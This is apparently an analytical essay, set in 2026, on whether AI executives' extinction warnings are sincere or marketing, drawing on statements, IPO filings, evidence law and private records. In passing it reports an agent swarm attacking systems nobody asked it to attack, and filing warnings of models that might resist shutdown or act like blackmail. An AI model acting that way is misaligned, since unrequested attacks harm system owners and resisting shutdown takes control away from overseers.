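| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015) | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" (January 2023); doesn't think everyone will go extinct (November 2023) | Superintelligence is still the greatest threat (October 2025); progress should be slower than it could be (September 2026) |
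| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Sees no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity (2017) | 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilization (October 2023) | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025); companies must slow down (September 2026) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is probably the biggest existential threat (2014) | AI is one of the biggest risks to civilization (February 2023) | 20% chance of annihilation (February 2025); supports a slowdown (September 2026) |
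| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | | The world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change (October 2023) | Thinking there is nothing to worry about "seems insane" (February 2025); agrees with Amodei's direction (September 2026) |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up" (June 2023) | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" (September 2026) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Nothing that the field will build in the next year poses an existential risk (April 2024) | Rejects a coordinated slowdown (September 2026) |
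| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | | Has never worried about the technology (November 2023) | "We don't need any new laws" (September 2026) |

Each collection reflects its maker's purpose. ControlAI's list omits Altman's reassurance of November 2023, which Lovely quotes. But it does quote the two statements behind Amodei's often-repeated figure of 10% to 25%, neither of which mentions extinction.

Other executives have said less, or have tried to reassure. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone "overhyped" in 2018. His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised generative AI in an April 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on *Good Morning America* in 2023, called for regulation. Yann LeCun, who attended a meeting that Zuckerberg arranged in 2014 to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, has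 become one of the most outspoken critics accusing AI companies of spreading fear to win over regulators. In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a high risk would make humanity unite to reduce it.

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed its direction on X within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody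 had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, a disaster that would cost perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars but would not be extinction. He did not propose a halt, and in a second essay in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees with that line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

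### Three versions of the marketing charge

Critics who call these warnings marketing mean at least three things: that warning of danger advertises the product's power, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is causing now, or that fear leads to rules that favor the leading companies.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a strong case for the charge of advertising. AI companies have spent enormous sums on a business model that is still speculative, so investors have to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suggests that nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can cause extinction, and that such a technology could surely do routine work such as answering a customer's email. He accepts that the risk may be real but says the warnings help to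 sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so proof that Amodei is sincere wouldn't refute his argument.

Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are speaking in good faith. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) adds that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors.

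Altman has made the same accusation against a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations and warned about what it could do in cyberattacks. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. Five months later he agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

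The charge of distraction is that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives found a new strategy, which is to talk about future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones. In early 2023 politicians were debating discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Kayser-Bril found that US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction,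 and seconds later she praised the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

This sequence shows that the extinction warning reached a powerful politician who later favored weaker rules, but not that the warning caused her to do so or that its signers hoped it would. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it than followed a secret plan. People can also regret the distraction without suspecting anyone's motives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was glad that Coxon had revealed what people at the labs were thinking, but he complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's existing harms worse.

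The last charge is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. A law based on the idea that AI is too dangerous for all but a few careful companies would protect those companies from start-ups and from anyone who gives models away. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a libertarian version of the charge, blaming the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and put fewer people in control of it.

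Some of the executives' proposals invite this suspicion. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, and Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models because officials lack the technical knowledge. Nadella, who supports pacing, warned that "a handful of entities" must not control it.

The last two charges seem to conflict, because in one, executives talk about extinction to escape regulation, and in the other, they do it to get regulation. A critic can hold both by specifying which rules the companies want and which they fear. Kayser-Bril, for example, suggests that they wanted to avoid binding law on existing harms while presenting themselves as the only people able to control AI. A critic who doesn't specify this can treat whatever a company says about regulation as proof of its bad motives.

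### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander considers all three stories "clearly false". He argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's best-known outside experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and began to campaign publicly about the danger in 2023. (He also cites a survey of mostly academic researchers and several people who have left AI companies.) Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also notes that Hinton quit a job at Google that year to campaign. Hinton then had no employer to promote, but his time at Google means he is not a wholly outside witness. Bengio is a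 better example, since Lovely writes that he resisted "the siren song of Big Tech". LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If financial interests determined what these three said, they seem to have encouraged calm, though three people are too few to prove much.

The outside experts' concern shows that the companies didn't invent the fear of extinction and that people hold it without being paid to. But a company can promote a worry for profit even when independent scientists share it, as a drug company does when it advertises a real disease.

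Alexander's evidence about the past is mostly about Amodei, who he says wasn't working in technology in 2013 when he began discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. But Amodei was discussing it by 2011, and the records from both years show him questioning the arguments for the danger more than warning of it.

In May 2011 Dario Amodei joined a call between Holden Karnofsky, who assessed charities at GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They discussed the Singularity Institute, later named MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. According to the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Amodei understood the case for caution but suspected that the comparison might be "completely off". "There may or may not be a bomb," he said, and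 the actions that people associate with defusing it might be the ones that set it off.

The discussion Alexander cites took place on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) summarized the disagreements. Yudkowsky described an AI that has the goal of producing smiling faces and so fills the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, found that kind of failure implausible. They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions, while Yudkowsky expected those workings to be opaque at first. The transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) shows that Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad.

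Amodei may still have thought AI was dangerous, since a person can reject one account of how AI goes wrong and still fear others. He also spent an afternoon on the subject, which he probably would not have done if he thought it was silly. But Alexander is wrong that these were "the exact same warnings" Amodei gives now. The record from 2016 and 2017 supports Alexander much better. By then Amodei was an ordinary OpenAI employee who had helped write a paper on AI safety problems. He said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get rival labs to cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, and says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research.

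Amodei's early doubts make him a slightly better witness, because he heard Yudkowsky's arguments in person and disputed several of them, so he wasn't just adopting a teacher's opinions. But since he became more worried after joining the industry, his change of mind could reflect what he learned there, the influence of the people around him, or both.

Altman's early statements have a different weakness. Fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, as Jacobin notes, so a warning in 2015 could have helped to attract people and money to a company that didn't exist yet. Proof that somebody was sincere ten years ago also doesn't show that what they emphasize today is free of self-interest. Even if everything in a chief executive's essay is true, self-interest can shape which sincere beliefs they include, when they publish it and which laws they recommend.

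The remaining argument against the marketing charge is that warning of catastrophe would be a poor way to sell a product. Some of the best support for this comes from Kayser-Bril, who observes that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played the danger down. Executives have every reason to seek good publicity, but they have almost never sought it by saying that their product might kill customers. Fear also attracts politicians. In September 2026, besides Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban, legislators were pleading with the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on the threat.

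A company would be foolish to start a panic about its own product, but joining in may be sensible once the public is already afraid. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The warnings also don't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have been relieved that the limits were so mild, but it does show that a company can call for a slowdown without its shares falling.

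### What each explanation predicts

An executive can believe a warning and also profit from it, so the choice between marketing and sincerity is partly a false one. Still, the two explanations predict different things about who will give warnings, when, and what rules they will ask for.

In December 2024, Lovely found that the companies making the most from AI talked least about extinction, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such talk helped to sell AI. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nvidia's market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years, and its chief executive told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Zuckerberg's meeting with Musk in 2014 is even more revealing, because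 Zuckerberg evidently thought that fear of AI was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, he didn't want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

This is strong evidence against a conspiracy of Big Tech as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips that customers want today, and Meta has advertising revenue. A lab that needs investors to pay for a superintelligence has more reason to make superintelligence sound near and powerful. One of Lovely's readers similarly suggested that technology executives might take different positions because their companies have different market strategies. The pattern has also weakened since 2024, now that Pichai has called the risk high and Nadella has welcomed pacing.

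Advertisements provide another check, because companies decide what goes in them. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The ones he describes show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If danger helped sell AI to ordinary customers, some of the commercials should have mentioned it. Serazio's argument works better for investors, who don't base their decisions on television commercials.

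The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence on whether they were marketing. If they were, they should have increased when the companies needed money. Altman instead became more cheerful as OpenAI approached profitability, saying in November 2023 that he expected "the best world ever" and not mentioning extinction in a September 2024 essay. Amodei, too, published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 about how well things could go, partly to shed his reputation as a doomer. Lovely attributes the change to investors, lawyers and above all the fear of regulation, but allows that the executives' views may have changed. If Lovely is right, both men were under commercial pressure to sound less worried than they were, which makes their remaining warnings better evidence of sincerity.

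But by October 2025 Altman was again calling superintelligence the greatest threat, and Amodei's loudest warning came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On the same weekend, Altman ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. The charge that the companies were frightening people to promote their shares therefore fits Anthropic's plans better than OpenAI's.

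Three explanations fit the burst of statements in September 2026. Anthropic was about to go public, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and by Amodei's account the technology had just become more dangerous. Amodei's second essay helps a little in choosing among them. He published it on 30 November, after the election and after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, and he was now proposing specific legislation. This counts against the electoral explanation, because an "election-season psyop" should have ended with the election season. It hardly affects the financial explanation, because a company with a share price to support might keep making such statements.

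If AI companies were seeking regulatory capture, we would expect the leading ones to support strict rules, preferably ones that small competitors can't afford to follow. Yet Google, OpenAI and Meta fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. In 2026 Zuckerberg and Huang were still saying that companies could be trusted to pace themselves. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders are among those spreading the story that AI safety is a psyop, because they want AI to stay unregulated. Some of the people promoting the marketing charge therefore have an interest in doing so, but that doesn't refute the charge, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute Amodei's claims.

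A company might fight a state law and still welcome a national one that it helped to write. OpenAI now says it supports mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei wants the government to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside its offices. Whether this is regulatory capture depends on the details of the rules. A rule that applies only to the few companies with the most powerful models leaves small companies alone, whereas a license that every developer must buy would mainly burden the small ones.

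Sacks's dare is a weak test of sincerity, because a company that sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to slow down alone, for the reason Marks gave about less responsible rivals. Amodei applies that reasoning to China, and says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. He proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. A sincere company in a race might do that, but so might a cynical one that wanted credit for restraint while slowing down as little as possible. Some people who fear AI themselves were unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after reading the second he thought 85 would have been more accurate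 than 50.

### How much a public warning is worth

The argument about marketing has less effect on how dangerous a listener should think AI is than its heat suggests. Take again the illustrative developer who would believe in the danger with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.4 if it weren't, and who would say so with probability 0.9 if they believed it. Suppose now that this person runs a company, and that doom is such good publicity that they would give the warning with probability 0.8 even without believing it. The likelihood ratio is then:

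(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.88/0.84, or about 1.05

On these numbers, a listener who started at 5% and fully accepts the marketing charge moves to about 5.2%. If Lovely is right that warnings are bad for business, an executive who doesn't believe the warning might give it with probability only 0.05. The ratio then rises to 0.73/0.39, or about 1.87, and a listener who completely rejects the charge moves from 5% to about 9%.

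Reassurances deserve the same discount. Suppose an executive who privately feared AI would deny the danger with probability 0.6, to protect the business, and one who didn't fear it would deny it with probability 0.9. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.78, or about 0.85, and lowers a listener's estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous from 5% to 4.3%. Huang has a commercial interest too, because he sells the chips used for AI, so anyone who ignores Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should give Huang's reassurances little more weight.

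A long public record can still show whether someone has said the same thing over the years and to different audiences. Musk gave a 20% chance of annihilation in February 2025 and told Senator Ted Cruz 10% to 20% a month later, more than ten years after he began warning about AI. Amodei's upper figure was 25% in both 2023 and 2025. Altman's record is less steady, and his statements alone don't show whether his beliefs changed or only his audience did. Consistency makes it less likely that a speaker invented the fear for a particular share sale or election. It doesn't make the fear more likely to be correct, because people can repeat a mistake for decades. Musk and Zuckerberg can't both be right, yet Zuckerberg has played down the danger since at least 2016, nearly as long as Musk has been warning about it.

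## Filings, private records and conduct as tests of sincerity

Executives choose what to say in their public warnings and are seldom penalized for exaggerating. But investors can sue a company over what it tells them, and people write more freely in emails and diaries that they don't expect outsiders to read. A company's conduct can also be compared with its warnings, and critics often complain that AI companies act as if they don't believe their own. Courts have long had to decide which statements to trust, and American federal courts have written rules for doing so.

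### What the hearsay rules trust

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Federal courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker can't testify, a judge may admit a statement that so clearly threatened the speaker's finances, or exposed them to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

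The Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car, and he confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to someone else. The Court held that only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker qualify, since a person can easily mix truth with lies. The same distinction applies to a chief executive's essay. Dario Amodei may have hurt Anthropic by writing that AI was advancing dangerously fast, but he may have helped it by asking the government to hold competitors to Anthropic's standards. His candor about the danger doesn't show that he was sincere about the regulation.

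Rule 801(d)(2) allows a party to use its opponent's own statements against it, including statements the opponent's employees made about their work while employed there. The statement need not have been against anyone's interest. The drafting committee explained that the rule requires no guarantee of trustworthiness because it follows from the adversary system, in which a party can hardly complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. A court can therefore admit an internal email without finding it believable. Someone suing Anthropic might get Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate admitted, though Anthropic would reply that the estimate was personal and outside the scope of his job. A party cannot use the rule to introduce its own statements, so Anthropic could not use it to introduce Amodei's old warnings in its own favor.

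Rule 803(3) comes closest to the distinction between sincerity and reliability. It allows a court to admit a person's statement about their state of mind as evidence of that state of mind, but not to admit a statement of belief as evidence that the belief is true, except in disputes over wills. An executive's email saying they were frightened of a new model could help prove that they were frightened, but not that the model was dangerous.

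### When an opinion misleads investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy newly registered shares sue if the company's registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But much of what AI companies say about the future is opinion, which isn't obviously true or false when they state it.

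In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when a company is liable for stating an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Stating an opinion can still make a company liable in two main ways. First, anyone who states an opinion asserts at least one fact, that they hold it, so the statement is false if they don't. Second, an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government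 disagrees.

The Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that counts against their opinions, and it expected investors to read an opinion together with the hedges around it. A company can therefore protect itself by admitting when its opinion has a weak basis. This makes a registration statement better evidence of what a company believes than a post on X.

### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic came under these rules when it sold shares to the public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and began trading on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling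 blackmail", according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the October version, Anthropic acknowledged that people within the company share the concern, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

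These passages are risk factors, which the Securities and Exchange Commission requires so that investors know how they might lose money. They also protect the company, because an investor who loses money will find it hard to sue over a danger that the company described in advance. Leaving out a necessary warning could cost the company billions, and adding an unnecessary one costs little, so a careful lawyer would probably have mentioned extinction even if Anthropic's leaders privately thought the idea absurd, especially after its staff had talked about it so publicly. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, the head of its alignment science team would be on record contradicting the filing. The risk factor therefore isn't independent confirmation of Hubinger's post, because the post was one reason to write it.

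Companies differ in how much they warn, so boilerplate doesn't fully explain their warnings. The Straits Times found that risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's draft, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. But page counts seem to be a poor guide to a leader's fears. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, puts the chance of annihilation at 20%, and many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks and its dispute with the Pentagon.

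Some readers thought Anthropic had warned too little in its filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concluded that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. If so, the filing reflects opposite pressures, since lawyers want to warn of everything and sellers of shares don't want to frighten buyers. Neither pressure depends much on what Amodei believes. Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had jokingly imagined a risk factor offering "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilization. Companies can use the same legal formula for any danger.

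Anthropic's revisions are more informative than the warnings themselves. In October it wrote that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions and found that on 2 November Anthropic added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. Anthropic had a legal reason to make the change, because courts have allowed investors to sue companies for describing something that has already happened as only a risk. In 2021, for example, a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against Alphabet over a privacy flaw that investors said Google already knew about. If Anthropic made the change because it feared being sued for hiding a missed acceleration, that is a good reason to believe it did miss one.

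The second amendment concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy defines it partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI itself plausibly responsible for a substantial part. It is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" this. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

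An investor who wanted to challenge this determination under *Omnicare* would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or had hidden something about how it was reached. Anthropic made the second harder to show by stating that it was relying on expectations. As Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, but they can't judge whether that expectation is justified.

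It is also unclear whether the statement was against Anthropic's interest. Faster research alarms people who fear recursive self-improvement, but investors in AI companies hope for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed. The statement is also about speed, and someone who expects only good from faster progress could agree with all of it. The determination therefore supports one premise of Hubinger's fear but does not show that the rest is sound.

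METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with the unredacted version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97.

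The public sentence was true, but METR thought the published report understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The report was not a securities filing, but the *Omnicare* rule on omissions is meant to catch this sort of gap. The episode counts against the view that Anthropic exaggerates to impress people, because the company made its progress look slower in public than its own figures suggested.

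### What private records have shown

The largest collection of private records comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company and Sam Altman in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In a May 2015 email made public through the case, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Although the email was private, it has the same weakness as Altman's public warnings that year, because he was also making a pitch to a very rich man who feared both AI and Google and who soon helped pay for the new lab.

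In September 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman during a dispute over who would control a planned for-profit company. They objected that Musk might end up with absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote this privately, at some risk to their relationship with Musk, who was OpenAI's main donor. Their fear was about who would control AI rather than about AI killing everyone.

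Brockman's personal notes are closer to the private diary in the earlier calculation. In late 2017 he wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then switched to a for-profit three months later, it would have been a lie. The judge cited his notes when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had taken them out of context. Either way, the notes are about money and corporate structure, and they don't show how dangerous Brockman thought AI was.

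Other records concern Altman's honesty. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, and that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 article on Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on Sutskever's memos and on private notes by Amodei, who had worked under Altman and now runs a competing company. If these colleagues are right, Altman's word deserves less weight on any subject, including when he says AI is safe.

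None of these records shows a leader warning the public about AI while privately thinking it harmless, which the most serious form of the marketing charge would require. They don't contain a private p(doom) either. These absences are only weak evidence, because Musk's lawyers were looking for documents about broken promises and money and had little reason to show the court what anyone thought about extinction.

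### ExxonMobil's projections

Many people who hope to find such documents have ExxonMobil in mind. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average, the scientists expected warming of about 0.2°C per decade, in line with independent academic and government models. Yet for years the company publicly stressed that climate science was uncertain.

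Because the documents were internal, they showed what the company's scientists really thought. The scientists also used physical models and made predictions that thermometers could check, so later researchers could show that they had been right. An internal AI company memo that estimated a 10% chance of extinction would show what people at the company really thought, but researchers couldn't check the estimate in the same way.

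Some private forecasts at AI companies resemble ExxonMobil's in that time will test them. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. If it published those forecasts in a few years, anyone could check their accuracy, and a good record would make its predictions about self-improving AI more believable. Critics usually suspect AI companies of being more alarming in public than in private, whereas ExxonMobil's public statements were more reassuring than its private science.

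### Inferring belief from conduct

When critics lack documents, they argue from behavior. They say that if AI companies believed their own warnings, they would not sell shares, rent out chips or keep building. This argument depends on how a believer would behave and on which belief the critic is testing, since thinking that superintelligence is near is different from thinking that it is dangerous.

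Share sales reveal little about what Anthropic's stockholders and employees believe about AI. Existing stockholders sold some of their shares in the public offering, and Anthropic received none of that money, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*, 2026). Someone who was sure that superintelligence would soon make the company enormously valuable might have kept all their shares, but someone who thought that everybody might die within the decade would have less reason to save, and so more reason to sell. Financial advisers would also tell a person whose wealth is nearly all in one company to sell some of their shares, whatever that person believed about AI.

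Google's rental of AI chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind, looks more telling. It seems reckless if those chips will soon produce a superintelligence and only the first company to build one will win. But Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, so it profits if its rival succeeds. Its leaders may also be unsure what will happen. A company that gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving soon still needs customers in case it doesn't. Uncertainty could also explain why someone would build a technology they fear. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go really badly, which leaves 75% for outcomes he might consider worth pursuing. His conduct would be hard to explain if he *expected* catastrophe, but he hasn't said that he does.

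When asked why they don't stop, AI developers usually answer, as Samuel Marks did, that less responsible rivals would carry on. Anthropic's safety policy cites a "collective action problem" and says the company can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Continuing to compete also takes money. By early November, Anthropic had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter level of $17.0 billion a quarter.

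A commitment of that size suggests that Anthropic's leaders really do expect AI to become much more valuable, since the commitment would be ruinous if AI stopped improving or customers stopped buying it. But they could expect that without thinking AI is dangerous at all.

The race argument can excuse nearly anything, which is a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of companies whose leaders feared catastrophe would keep building, compared with 98% of those whose leaders did not. A company's decision to keep building would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, for the claim that its leaders are afraid, so it would barely be evidence against their sincerity. A decision to stop would have a ratio of 0.1/0.02, or 5. Critics have mostly argued from what nearly every company does, which is weaker evidence than unusual conduct.

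Conduct also reveals more when the race doesn't excuse it. Fear of losing to reckless rivals gives a company no reason to oppose a rule that would bind those rivals too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favors rules of that kind as well as voluntary steps to slow down, according to Fortune (2026), but what the company's lobbyists do is a better test than what he says. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes accusations that Anthropic opposed independent agencies and enforcement before harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight, and that it quietly weakened its safety policy. The critic's conclusion that the company's real mission is commercial and strategic goes too far, because a company that feared losing the race might also weaken its policy, and any company could oppose a bill because it was badly drafted.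 But if a company opposed every binding rule, whatever its terms, it would be hard to believe that it was racing reluctantly.

The share of computing power a company gives to safety is another test, though nobody has worked out what share a sincerely worried company would choose. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, The Straits Times reported. That looks small beside Hubinger's 10%, but some safety research needs more thought than computation. A company's own promise gives a better standard. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligence. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then. The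 race between AI developers is a poor excuse for this, because OpenAI was already in it when it made the promise.

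## Resignations, endorsements by colleagues and joint letters

Ordinary employees who are afraid of what they are building can resign, back a colleague who has resigned, or sign a letter, but they don't write the company's filings or decide how much computing power goes to safety. Those who resign usually give up the most. The resignation that made the appeal to insiders famous is well documented, though reporters disagree about some of its basic facts.

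### The Coxon case

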